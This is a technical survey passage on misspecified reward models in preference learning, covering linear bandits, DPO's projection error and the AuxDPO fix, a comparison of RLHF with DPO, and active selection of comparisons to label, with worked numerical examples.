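*Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (Dong and Yang, 2023) shows that the factor $\sqrt d$ can be avoided if only a few of the features matter. If $s$ features have nonzero weights, a learner can find an action with a gap of order $\varepsilon$ after about $\varepsilon^{-s}\binom ds$ trials. That is far fewer than a number exponential in $d$, but it is still about 118 million for two relevant features out of 768 and a misfit of 0.05. For some problems, reaching a gap close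 to $\varepsilon$ requires a number of trials that grows exponentially with $s$.

### When the margin is larger than the error

A recommendation is right whenever the error is smaller than the margin between the best action and the next. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest such margin in any context. Under the best design, the error in a reward difference is at most $\varepsilon(1+\sqrt d)$, so in the limit of many labels the greedy policy makes no mistakes at all if

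$$\varepsilon<\frac{\Delta}{1+\sqrt d}.$$

*On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) gives a threshold of the same order for learners that cannot choose their contexts. If $\varepsilon$ is below about $\Delta/\sqrt d$, then with high probability the paper's algorithm has a total regret of order $d^2/\Delta$, which does not grow with the number of rounds. Above that threshold, no algorithm can learn efficiently on every problem.

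The algorithm discards some rounds and fits the weights only to those in which the chosen action's features had a large length, meaning that earlier data gave little information about them. In an ordinary analysis, the allowance for misfit grows with the square root of the number of rounds in the fit. Keeping only the informative rounds limits that number to about $d^2/\Delta^2$. In every skipped round, the total error is below $\Delta$, and every inferior action is at least $\Delta$ worse than the best, so the choice must be correct.

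The constants in the proof are large. For 768 features and a margin $\Delta$ of 1, the ratio $\Delta/\sqrt d$ is 0.036, but the theorem requires a misfit below about 0.0001, even with no noise in the rewards. Because $\Delta$ is a minimum over all contexts, a single near-tie between two actions is enough to violate the condition. Near-ties are common among responses to a prompt, though choosing wrongly between two nearly equal responses loses little reward.

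### What carries over to comparisons

With comparisons, the developer fits the weights by maximum likelihood instead of least squares. The bound on amplification survives this change with an extra factor. Let $\ell$ be the log-odds of the choice in a comparison. If people follow the Bradley-Terry formula, $\ell$ equals the true reward difference $u$. The zero-derivative condition for the best fit is equivalent to

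$$\mathbb{E}_\rho\big[w\,(\ell-\hat\theta\cdot z)\,z\big]=0,$$

where $w$ is the slope of the logistic curve at some point between $\ell$ and $\hat\theta\cdot z$. The slope is always positive and never exceeds ¼. The maximum likelihood estimate is thus a least-squares fit to the log-odds, with weights $w$ that depend on the fit itself. Repeating the earlier derivation gives

$$|v\cdot(\hat\theta-\bar\theta)|\le\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{w_{\max}}{w_{\min}}}\;\|v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}.$$

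If no true or fitted reward difference exceeds 2, the extra factor is at most 1.5. If the differences go up to 5, the factor can reach 6.1, because comparisons in which one option is almost always preferred have little influence on the fit. In the bus example, the factor is 1 because all the labelled comparisons are alike, and the fitted weight is still −0.1. If each action's reward can be off by up to $\varepsilon$, a reward difference can be off by up to $2\varepsilon$, which doubles the bound.

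The lower bounds on search also apply to learning from comparisons, up to a factor of two. A learner that sees exact rewards can simulate a comparison by trying two actions and generating the label from their rewards. If some method could find a good action with $q$ comparisons, this learner could find one with $2q$ trials. The earlier example, which requires 13 billion trials, would therefore still require at least 6.5 billion comparisons.

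The upper bounds for bandits are harder to transfer because the algorithms of Foster and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues fit numerical rewards. Regret also means something different when a learner has to show people two actions at once. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) describes two standard definitions, one that averages the gaps of both actions and one that counts only the gap of the better action. Under the first, every inferior response a learner shows adds to its regret, even if it shows the best one beside it.

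*Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (2026) gives separate guarantees for learning from comparisons when the model is correct and when an adversary corrupts some labels. A developer could treat a misfit as a small corruption in every round. Zhang and colleagues note that for numerical rewards this gives a regret of order $d\varepsilon n$, which is a factor of $\sqrt d$ worse than a direct analysis gives. Something similar may be possible for comparisons, but the loss would have to be worked out separately.

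The largest difference is that a bandit learner acts on its estimates, so if it overestimates an action, it tries that action and sees the actual result. A reward model fitted once to a fixed set of comparisons gets no such correction. That is why the gap in the bus example persists with unlimited labels, while the lower bounds on search no longer apply once the learner has tried every action.

### Badly wrong models that still choose well

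All of these bounds describe the worst case for a given $\varepsilon$. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, asked instead which problems are safe even when $\varepsilon$ is large. Their first example has two actions and one feature, which equals 3 for action 1 and 1 for action 2. A linear model with weight $\theta$ scores the actions at $3\theta$ and $\theta$, so it recommends action 1 whenever $\theta$ is positive.

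If the true rewards are 20 and 18, the best weight is 9.5. It predicts 28.5 and 9.5, and both predictions are off by 8.5, more than four times the margin of 2. After $n_1$ observations of action 1 and $n_2$ of action 2, without noise, the least-squares weight is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{3n_1\mu_1+n_2\mu_2}{9n_1+n_2},$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the true rewards. This is a weighted average of $\mu_1/3$, the weight that fits action 1 exactly, and $\mu_2$, the weight that fits action 2 exactly. Here those are 6.67 and 18. Every average of the two is positive, so the model recommends action 1, correctly, whatever the mix of observations.

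The same formula gives very different results for other rewards:

| True rewards | Margin | Misfit | Weight that fits action 1 | Weight that fits action 2 | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 18 | 2 | 8.5 | 6.67 | 18 | Action 1, always right |
| 2 and −1 | 3 | 1.25 | 0.67 | −1 | Action 1 (right) if $n_2<6n_1$, action 2 (wrong) if $n_2>6n_1$ |
| −1 and −2 | 1 | 1.25 | −0.33 | −2 | Action 2, always wrong |

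In the second row, the numerator is $6n_1-n_2$, so the choice flips once the learner has sampled action 2 more than six times as often as action 1. The misfit is much smaller than in the first row and the margin is larger, yet only this problem is fragile. So the size of the misfit relative to the margin is a poor guide to whether an individual problem is safe.

A learner that chooses actions using its own estimates can make its error worse. When actions 1 and 2 have rewards 2 and −1, a greedy learner that starts with one observation of each will keep choosing action 1. If it instead starts with seven observations of action 2 and one of action 1, it will choose action 2, and each new observation of action 2 will push the weight further in the wrong direction.

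If the pair of true rewards is equally likely to point in any direction from zero, a quarter of pairs are always safe with these features and another quarter are always wrong. In the remaining half, one reward is positive and the other negative, and the outcome depends on the mix.

### The test for one context and for many

Banerjee and Gopalan turn this into a general test. With $d$ features, any $d$ actions whose features are linearly independent determine a unique weight vector that reproduces their true rewards exactly. If the truly best action ranks first under every weight vector obtained this way, then least squares will also rank it first under any sampling distribution that determines the weights. They call the set of reward vectors that pass this test the "robust observation region".

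The proof uses Anders Forsgren's 1996 result that every weighted least-squares fit is an average of these exact fits. The model weights that rank a particular action first form a convex set, so if all the exact fits lie in it, their averages do too. The converse also holds, because a learner that samples only $d$ of the actions learns the exact fit to those.

Because real rewards are noisy, a problem must also lie at least slightly inside the region's boundary. For such problems, Banerjee and Gopalan prove that two unmodified algorithms, LinUCB and $\varepsilon$-greedy, have regret of order $\sqrt n$, however large the misfit. The $\varepsilon$-greedy algorithm usually takes the action that looks best but sometimes tries one at random. This is consistent with the worst-case results, because the hard problems in those proofs lie outside the region.

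The test works for comparisons as well, with log-odds in place of rewards, because the maximum likelihood estimate is a weighted least-squares fit to the log-odds. The three responses in the attention example of the last section (log-odds of 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2 for B over C) fail it. With the score of C set to zero, there are three exact fits:

| Comparisons that the scores reproduce | Score of A | Score of B | Ranked first |
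|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and A–C | 0.4 | 0 | A |
| A–B and B–C | 2.4 | 2 | A |
| A–C and B–C | 0.4 | 2 | B |

One of the three ranks B first, so some mixes of comparisons lead to the wrong recommendation.

With several contexts, the test pools all context-action pairs. Every exact fit to $d$ of these pairs, which may come from different contexts, must rank the best action first in every context. Adding contexts makes the test harder to pass because there are more fits to check and each must rank the best action first in more contexts.

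First, each new context rules out some of the acceptable weights. Suppose a second context has features 1 and 3 and true rewards −1 and −6. Its exact fits are −1 and −2, and any negative weight correctly ranks its first action higher, so it passes the test by itself. The context with rewards 20 and 18 also passes by itself but needs a positive weight. Together they fail because no weight ranks the actions correctly in both. The travel app with one feature and two kinds of weather failed for the same reason. If rain had only reduced the bicycle's advantage from 1 to 0.2, the exact fits would have been 1 and 0.2, and the app would have chosen correctly in any weather, even though the misfit would have been 0.4, twice the margin on rainy days.

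Second, there are many more exact fits to check, and each must be right in contexts that were not used to fit it. In the careless-clicks example of the last section, the weights that fitted both labelled contexts exactly gave the wrong answer in a third. The number of fits also grows very fast with the number of comparisons. With ten features, twelve comparisons give at most 66 fits to check, and a hundred comparisons can give about 17 trillion.

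A developer can rarely run the full test, because it requires the true reward, or the true log-odds, in every context where people will use the system. The test is also stricter than necessary for any one survey, because it requires the right choice under every possible mix of labels, and a developer has only one mix. For example, with rewards 2 and −1, sampling the two actions equally gives a weight of 0.5 and the right recommendation, even though the problem fails the test.

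## The same error in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a reward model first, so the language model also serves as the reward model. If it can't represent the policy that the true rewards imply, DPO makes the same kind of lasting error as a reward model with too few features.

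### The reward inside a policy

In two-stage RLHF, developers fit a reward $\hat r$ and then look for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$J(\pi;\hat r)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\hat r(x,a)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, usually the language model as it was before this training, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from it. If $\pi$ can be any probability distribution, the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward:

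$$\pi(a\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,a)/\beta}}{Z(x)}
\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad
\hat r(x,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. It is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels from the Bradley-Terry formula, and the chance that a person prefers $a$ to $a'$ becomes

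$$\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a'\mid x)}\right).$$

DPO puts this probability into the usual log-loss and adjusts the language model's own parameters to minimize it. The term $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is called the implicit reward. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of one response while halving that of another. The difference in implicit reward is then $0.1\times\log 4$, or about 0.14, so the predicted share of people who prefer the first response is 53%. With DPO, developers don't need to train a separate reward model or generate new responses throughout the second stage.

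### Why a limited policy class is a limited reward class

The derivation assumed that $\pi$ could be any distribution, but a real language model has $d$ parameters, far fewer than the number $m$ of possible prompt-response pairs. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) points out that the model's implicit rewards therefore form only a $d$-dimensional surface in an $m$-dimensional space. By the equivalence above, the true reward lies on that surface, up to a constant for each prompt, exactly when the model can represent the best policy for that reward.

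If the policy class can't express the true reward, DPO projects that reward onto the surface of rewards the class can express. Gopalan and colleagues prove that this is the same KL projection that fitting a misspecified reward model performs, with each pair of responses weighted by how often people compared it.

The link to linear reward models is exact for loglinear policies, which have the form $\pi_\theta(a\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x,a)}$. The implicit reward difference between two responses is then $\beta\,\theta\cdot z$, where $z$ is the difference between their features, so DPO is logistic regression on $z$. The same holds approximately for a neural network near the reference policy, where the features are the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)$ at the reference parameters. A large $\beta$ keeps the trained policy close enough to the reference for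 this approximation to be accurate.

### Three responses and one parameter

Gopalan and colleagues show how much harm the projection can do with a single prompt and three responses, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third, and the policy has one parameter:

$$\pi_\theta=\frac{(e^{\theta},\,e^{-\theta},\,1)}{1+e^{\theta}+e^{-\theta}}.$$

The policy's implicit rewards are $\beta\theta\,(1,-1,0)$ plus a constant, so it can raise response 1 above response 3 only by lowering response 2 below response 3, even though response 2 is the best of the three.

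Suppose people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and labels are unlimited. Let $n_{12}$, $n_{13}$ and $n_{23}$ be the relative numbers of comparisons for the three pairs. Setting the derivative of the log-loss to zero gives

$$2n_{12}\big[\sigma(2\beta\theta)-\sigma(-1)\big]+n_{13}\big[\sigma(\beta\theta)-\sigma(1)\big]-n_{23}\big[\sigma(-\beta\theta)-\sigma(2)\big]=0.$$

If most comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, the middle term dominates and makes $\theta$ positive, because response 1 really is better than response 3. Gopalan and colleagues report the first two trained policies in the table, and the values of those policies match this equation with $\beta=1$. The last three follow from the same equation.

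| Comparisons of 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3 | $\theta$ | Probabilities of responses 1, 2 and 3 | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.00 |
| 5, 50 and 5 | 0.40 | 47%, 21%, 32% | 0.90 |
| 10, 10 and 10 | −0.43 | 21%, 48%, 31% | 1.17 |
| Only 1–3 | 1.00 | 67%, 9%, 24% | 0.85 |
| Only 1–2 | −0.50 | 19%, 51%, 31% | 1.20 |
| Only 2–3 | −2.00 | 2%, 87%, 12% | 1.75 |

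With counts of 5, 50 and 5, the best response becomes the least likely, and the average reward falls below that of the untrained policy. A greedy policy would choose response 1, with a gap of 1. If the other two pairs are equally common, the reversal begins once comparisons of responses 1 and 3 make up more than about 65% of the total.

Labelling only responses 2 and 3 gives the highest average reward in the table but moves the policy too far for a penalty of $\beta=1$. After subtracting the penalty, the policy scores 1.09, while the best value of $\theta$, about −1.00, scores 1.15. Some mix of 1–2 and 2–3 comparisons would lead DPO to that value, but a developer would have to know the true rewards to choose the mix.

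Two-stage RLHF avoids the reversal if its reward model can represent all three rewards. The first stage learns the rewards 1, 2 and 0 from any of the mixes that link all three responses, and the second stage finds $\theta\approx-1.00$, which has an average true reward of 1.42. With accurate rewards, the second stage can never lower the average reward below that of the reference policy, because it could always stay at that policy, where the penalty is zero. The policy has only one parameter, so both methods have to compromise. The second stage of RLHF sets $\theta$ to maximize the average reward of the policy's own responses, minus the penalty, while DPO sets it to best predict the labels.

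### Whether coverage is enough

Yuda Song and colleagues argued in 2024 that DPO needs global coverage, meaning that no policy in the class makes any response more than $C$ times as likely as the reference policy does. The three-response example satisfies this condition with $C=3$, because the reference policy gives each response probability one third and no probability can exceed one. People in the example also compare every pair of responses. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage is not sufficient for DPO to reach the best policy.

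The conclusion is correct, but the reversal requires very uneven counts. If developers drew both responses at random from this reference policy, the three pairs would come up equally often. With equal counts, $\theta$ has the right sign whatever the true rewards of the three responses are, though its size can still be wrong. Here it is −0.43 instead of −1.00. The reversal is therefore a risk for developers who compare responses from other models, or who label some kinds of pairs much more often than others.

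### Adding offsets to the implicit reward

Gopalan and colleagues propose a repair called AuxDPO. It adds an adjustable offset $\delta$ to each response's implicit reward, so that the sum can match the true reward even when the policy alone can't. Unrestricted offsets would explain the labels without teaching the policy anything. AuxDPO therefore allows only offsets that would not change the policy chosen by the second stage of RLHF, at least near the reference policy:

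$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(x,a)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_0}(a\mid x)\big]=0,$$

where $\theta_0$ are the reference parameters.

With the three responses, this condition requires the offsets of responses 1 and 2 to be equal. A small change in $\theta$ moves probability between those two and barely affects response 3, so an equal bonus for both gives no reason to move in either direction. The true rewards then split in only one way, apart from a constant:

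$$(1,2,0)=-\tfrac12\,(1,-1,0)+(1.5,\,1.5,\,0).$$

The first part is the implicit reward and the second is the offset. With $\beta=1$, AuxDPO therefore reaches $\theta=-0.5$ under both the lopsided and the equal counts, with an average reward of 1.20. Two other variants of DPO in the same test, IPO and DPOP, ended at $\theta=0.10$ with an average reward of 0.97 under the lopsided counts, so they still favoured the wrong response.

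The repair removes the dependence on the counts, but $\theta=-0.5$ is only halfway to the best value of about −1.00. Gopalan and colleagues guarantee the best policy only when $\beta$ is large enough to keep that policy close to the reference policy, and $\beta=1$ is too small here. AuxDPO also can't make up for missing coverage. If nobody compared response 2 with either of the others, the labels would not determine $\theta$.

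### Tests on language models

Gopalan and colleagues also trained three language models and tested them on two benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions with ten options each, which they turned into preference data by treating the correct answer as preferred to a wrong one. RewardBench 2 has about 1,870 prompts with preferred and rejected responses. They trained either on 80% of a benchmark and tested on the rest, or on UltraFeedback and tested on the benchmark. The table gives the percentage change from the untrained model in how often the model scored the preferred response higher, first for DPO and then for AuxDPO.

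| Model | MMLU-Pro, same source | MMLU-Pro, after UltraFeedback | RewardBench 2, same source | RewardBench 2, after UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.1, 63.3 | 8.2, 14.3 | 56.0, 66.7 | 14.3, 32.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 39.6, 45.8 | 6.3, 12.5 | 77.2, 86.4 | 14.1, 43.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 53.1, 61.8 | 11.3, 22.2 | 55.1, 65.3 | −8.2, 18.4 |

AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve tests, but it did not always beat the other variants. IPO scored higher than AuxDPO, at 14.6, when the 1-billion-parameter Llama was trained on UltraFeedback and tested on MMLU-Pro.

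They also had the largest model write its own answers to MMLU-Pro. It answered 25.4% correctly before training. Training on UltraFeedback raised this to 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO, while training on MMLU-Pro itself raised it to 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. UltraFeedback training with DPO made the model worse at some subjects. Its accuracy in law, for example, fell from 27.3% to 23.6%, whereas AuxDPO raised it to 34.5%.

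These gains are large, but they are weaker evidence about misspecification than the three-response example. The condition on the offsets gives one equation per trainable parameter, and the largest model has about 8 billion parameters. UltraFeedback has about 340,000 comparisons, which give about 680,000 offsets. With so many more equations than unknowns, the only exact solution is normally to set every offset to zero. Having far more parameters than offsets also implies that, to a first approximation, the language model can already match any reward on the responses it was trained on, so any misfit would have to appear on other responses. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty on each small batch of data and add a term that keeps the offsets away from zero. This version differs from the one in their theorem, and it might help for a different reason, such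 as keeping the policy from fitting individual labels too closely.

A further experiment, in which training could change only part of each network, supports their explanation. They report that AuxDPO's advantage was especially clear when training could change only the last layer or a small set of added weights, as one would expect if the method corrects for a limited policy class. AuxDPO also used more memory, reserving about 81 gigabytes on most of the graphics processors, compared with 26 for DPO.

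### Which method wins when one class is limited

DPO isn't always worse than two-stage training, because two-stage training needs both the reward class and the policy class to be adequate. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* compares the methods according to which of the two classes is limited. The three responses can illustrate all four cases. Suppose a limited class has only the feature $(1,-1,0)$ and an adequate class is unrestricted. The table gives the average true reward for unlimited labels, equal counts and $\beta=1$, with the value after the penalty in brackets.

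| Reward class | Policy class | Two-stage RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Adequate | 1.58 (1.31) | 1.58 (1.31) |
| Adequate | Limited | 1.42 (1.15) | 1.17 (1.11) |
| Limited | Adequate | 1.17 (1.11) | 1.58 (1.31) |
| Limited | Limited | 1.17 (1.11) | 1.17 (1.11) |

When the reward model and the policy model are both adequate, two-stage training learns the true reward and then the best policy for it, and DPO reaches the same policy in one step.

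When the policy class is limited, two-stage training does at least as well as DPO, and can do better, because it learns the true reward and then finds the best policy in the class. In the paper's own example, DPO stays at the reference policy, but Gopalan and colleagues object that this depends on an unusually symmetric reward. Their three-response example shows that DPO can perform worse than the reference policy without such symmetry.

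When the reward class is limited, DPO does at least as well as training a policy on a learned reward model, because DPO never uses the faulty reward class. In the travel app example, the reward model has no rain feature and favours the bicycle by 0.78 in any weather, so it doesn't reward a policy for giving different advice on rainy days, even if the policy can distinguish them from dry ones. A DPO policy that can vary its advice in this way would learn from the labels that the bus is better on rainy days.

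When the reward class and the policy class are both limited, neither method is always better. If the reward class consists of exactly the implicit rewards of the policies in the policy class, the two methods produce the same policy, because the reward fit solves the same problem as DPO and the second stage returns the policy whose implicit reward was fitted. Otherwise, either method can do better. For example, two-stage training would keep nearly all of its advantage over DPO if the policy class were badly limited but the reward class missed the true reward only slightly.

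When the two classes match and both are limited, *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* finds that online DPO can beat both methods. In online DPO, people compare new responses from the current policy as training proceeds. Suppose developers draw both responses from the current policy and the reward differences are small. A step that reduces the DPO loss $L$ then points almost exactly towards a higher value of the true objective:

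$$-\nabla L\approx\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla J(\pi_\theta;r^*).$$

For the three responses, this process settles at $\theta\approx-0.87$, with an average reward of 1.36, even though the reward differences are not especially small. The value after the penalty is 1.15, almost the best the policy class allows. The process needs no new feature, only labels on different pairs, but developers have to keep changing the comparison distribution as the policy changes.

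### From reward error to policy loss

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* also bounds the policy's loss by the error in the reward. A short argument gives one such bound. Let $e=\hat r-r^*$ be the reward error, $\hat\pi$ the best policy in the class for the fitted reward and $\pi^\circ$ the best one for the true reward. Since $\hat\pi$ scores at least as well as $\pi^\circ$ under the fitted reward,

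$$J(\pi^\circ;r^*)-J(\hat\pi;r^*)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[e]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\circ}[e]\ \le\ D.$$

Here $D$ is the largest difference, over all prompts, between the errors of two responses to the same prompt. The middle expression shows that accuracy matters most for the responses the two policies produce.

If the policy class is unrestricted, the loss is exactly $\beta$ times the average KL divergence of $\hat\pi$ from $\pi^\circ$, and it can't exceed $D^2/(8\beta)$. This bound is the smaller of the two when $D$ is less than $8\beta$, and halving the reward error then cuts it to a quarter. For the limited reward class in the table, the fitted rewards are −0.43, 0.43 and 0 instead of 1, 2 and 0, so $D$ is about 1.57. The bounds are 1.57 and 0.31, and the actual loss after the penalty is 0.20.

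### A comparison that assumes the policy is adequate

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) compares two-stage training, which learns a reward model first, with DPO for linear rewards and loglinear policies. Its first version also covered true rewards that no linear model can reproduce. In that case, two-stage training has an extra error that is proportional to the mismatch between the linear model and the true reward, and more labels do not reduce it. DPO also has an extra error, but developers can control it by tuning $\beta$. The abstract of the published version no longer mentions this result.

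This result makes DPO look safer under misspecification because *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* assumes that the best penalized policy is loglinear, and therefore that the policy class contains it. Since policies and implicit rewards are equivalent, DPO can then represent the true reward even though the linear reward class cannot. The result thus applies when only the reward class is limited, and it agrees with the four-case comparison for that case. The three-response example points the other way because it violates the assumption: its best unrestricted policy gives the responses probabilities of 24%, 67% and 9%, which no value of $\theta$ produces.

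The paper differs more in its finite-sample results. When the reward and policy classes are both adequate, the error of two-stage training depends on the number of reward features, and that of DPO depends on the number of policy features. With the best $\beta$ for DPO, this is the main difference between the two bounds, so two-stage training needs fewer labels when the reward is simpler than the policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* reaches a similar conclusion for true rewards that depend on only a few features. This advantage fades as labels accumulate, unlike the gaps caused by a limited class.

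## Experiments on choosing which contexts to label

A learner that samples contexts at random may never get a label for the one context in ten thousand where its advice is wrong. A developer can instead use active learning, which means working out which comparison would be most informative and asking people to label it. This can save many labels when the model is correct, although the savings have varied across experiments with language models. When the model is misspecified, choosing comparisons this way also changes the reward that the fit converges to.

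### Labelling the most uncertain comparison

Das and colleagues propose an algorithm called Active Preference Optimization (APO), which repeats four steps:

1. Fit the weights to all the labels so far by maximum likelihood.
2. For every context and every pair of actions in it, compute the uncertainty $\|z\|_{H^{-1}}$, where $H$ is the information matrix from the coverage bound.
3. Ask a person about the context and pair with the largest uncertainty.
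4. Add the new label's information to $H$.

When the budget of $n$ labels runs out, APO averages the weights from all the rounds and uses the greedy policy for that average.

The guarantee follows from step 3. In every round, the comparison that APO labels is at least as uncertain as any comparison the final policy might get wrong. Each label also reduces the uncertainty in its own direction, so the labelled comparisons cannot stay uncertain for long. Apart from constants and logarithms, the gap at the worst context is therefore, with high probability, at most

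$$S^{3/2}\,d\,\sqrt{\frac{\kappa}{n}},\qquad \kappa=\max_{z,\,\theta}\frac{1}{\sigma'(\theta\cdot z)},$$

where $S$ is the greatest length the weights may have. Four times as many labels halve the bound.

The nonlinearity factor $\kappa$ is large when some comparisons could be nearly unanimous, because such labels provide little information about the size of a reward difference. Under the permitted weights, $\kappa$ is about 5 if reward differences can reach at most 1, and about 150 if they can reach 5. Das and colleagues believe the factor $\sqrt\kappa$ is unavoidable for gaps measured in rewards rather than in choice probabilities.

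This factor is what makes the bound uninformative on their own hard example. With $N$ contexts, the permitted weights there allow reward differences of up to $\alpha=2\log(N-1)$. Since $1/\sigma'(t)=e^t+2+e^{-t}$,

$$\kappa=(N-1)^2+2+(N-1)^{-2}\approx N^2.$$

With 10,000 contexts, even without the constants and logarithms, the bound needs about 29 billion labels to fall below 9.2, the largest gap possible in the example. Asking one person about every context would take only 10,000. (The theorem also requires the true weights to sum to zero, which they don't in this example, but the proof does not appear to use that condition.)

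APO does very well there. Before the first label, every feature difference has length 1 and every context is equally uncertain. If APO starts with an ordinary context, that label adds information about feature 1 only, so the odd context becomes the most uncertain and APO labels it second. Both people will choose the better action with a probability of 99.98%. The best permitted weights then point halfway between the two labelled feature differences, as the true weights do. The final policy averages in the poor early estimates, so it needs four labels to choose the better action in every context. Random selection with 100 labels fails at least 98% of the time.

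### Two experiments with language models

For their experiments, Das and colleagues simplified the algorithm. It chooses from a fixed pool of prompts, each with two responses, and sends them for labelling in batches. It also leaves the slope $\sigma'$ out of the information matrix, which becomes

$$V=\lambda I+\sum_i z_iz_i^\top.$$

This matrix does not depend on people's answers, so if the features are frozen, a developer could choose all the comparisons before collecting any labels. The algorithm also does not update $V$ within a batch, so it may pick several near-duplicates at once.

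The first experiment used film reviews from IMDb. Das and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 8,000 reviews and built a pool of 5,000 comparisons. A sentiment classifier replaced the labellers and always chose the more positive text. A reward model trained on 5% of the pool, selected by APO, was more accurate on 2,000 held-out comparisons than one trained on 40% selected at random. Das and colleagues then trained GPT-2 by reinforcement learning against a reward model from each method, using 10% of the pool for APO and 40% for random selection. The GPT-2 model trained with APO's reward model won 60:40 against the other, as scored by the classifier.

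If 5% means 250 comparisons, that is too few to determine the weights on all 768 features of the smallest GPT-2. The result may therefore depend on positive sentiment involving only a few directions among the features. The simulated labellers were also perfectly consistent, whereas real labellers would sometimes disagree.

The second experiment used Gemma-2b, a small open model from Google, and single-turn conversations from Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. A larger reward model, based on Mistral-7b, served as the true reward. Das and colleagues used it to sort about 17,300 comparisons by difficulty, and then built a training pool of 8,000 with extra weight on the hard ones:

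| Reward difference under the Mistral model | Share of available comparisons | Share of training pool |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 43% | 56% |
| 1 to 3 | 38% | 31% |
| Above 3 | 19% | 13% |

They say they chose this mix to show why selection matters, and that random sampling is more likely to do badly on it. APO's reward model was again more accurate for a given number of labels. Each method then used 2,000 labels to train a reward model and a policy. The Mistral model scored the two policies' responses to 2,000 test prompts, and APO again won 60:40.

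With 2,000 prompts, a 60:40 result is far outside the sampling error of about one percentage point. But Das and colleagues mention no repeated training runs, and two runs of the same method can produce different policies. The same model defined the true reward and judged the responses, so the result does not show that people would prefer APO's responses. Both experiments measured average performance, although the theory concerns performance in the worst context.

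### Other selection rules

In 2023, Viraj Mehta and colleagues proposed an active method that, as Das and colleagues describe it, chooses the context and one response by uncertainty and draws the other response at random. Das and colleagues object that a random response will nearly always lose, so the label provides little information. Mehta's guarantee also grows with $\kappa$ rather than $\sqrt\kappa$. It assumes that a response's reward and its average chance of winning are both linear in the same features, which is generally false under the Bradley-Terry model. On the film reviews, APO beat the initial model more often than Mehta's method did.

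In 2024, William Muldrew and colleagues proposed a heuristic that has no theoretical guarantee. It first picks the prompts on which the language model is least sure what to write, then the pairs of responses with the largest difference in implicit reward. *ActiveDPO* (2025) points out that labelling pairs with large estimated differences helps early on, when the labels correct many wrong estimates, but helps less later, when the model already ranks most of these pairs correctly. *ActiveDPO* instead chooses pairs using gradients with respect to the language model's parameters. These gradients tend to be larger for longer responses, so without rescaling, the rule favours long responses whether or not they are informative.

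Many other methods come from optimal experimental design. A D-optimal design makes the range of plausible weights as small as possible in volume, and a G-optimal design minimizes the largest uncertainty in any comparison. Kiefer and Wolfowitz's theorem shows that the same distribution of labels achieves both. The simplified version of APO approaches that distribution one label at a time, because

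$$\det(V+zz^\top)=\det(V)\,\big(1+\|z\|^2_{V^{-1}}\big),$$

and the volume shrinks as the determinant grows. The most uncertain comparison is thus also the one that reduces the volume most.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that such designs waste labels on questions that people have already settled. If the estimated reward difference is 3, give or take 1, the better response is clear. If it is 0.1, give or take 0.5, the better response is still in doubt, although the uncertainty is smaller. Their greedy rule therefore labels the comparison with the largest value of

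$$D(z)-|\hat\theta\cdot z|,$$

where $D(z)$ is the half-width of the confidence interval.

Zhao and Jun illustrate the reduction in labels with $d$ comparisons that each depend on a separate feature. All but one have a true difference of 1, and the last has a small difference $\epsilon$. To get every sign right, a G-optimal rule needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ labels, because it labels the easy comparisons as often as the hard one. The greedy rule needs on the order of $d+1/\epsilon^2$. For 768 features and $\epsilon=0.1$, that is 76,800 labels versus 868, ignoring constants and logarithms. They also report gains over existing methods on real preference data, in reward-model accuracy and in choosing the best of several responses.

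Whether the saving matters depends on the goal. Getting the last comparison wrong lowers the reward by only 0.1, which a developer who cares about the suboptimality gap may accept. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model must also rank the inferior responses correctly, which the gap does not measure. A version of APO for general reward models already avoids some of the waste by dropping a response once another clearly beats it, and by no longer labelling a context once only one response remains.

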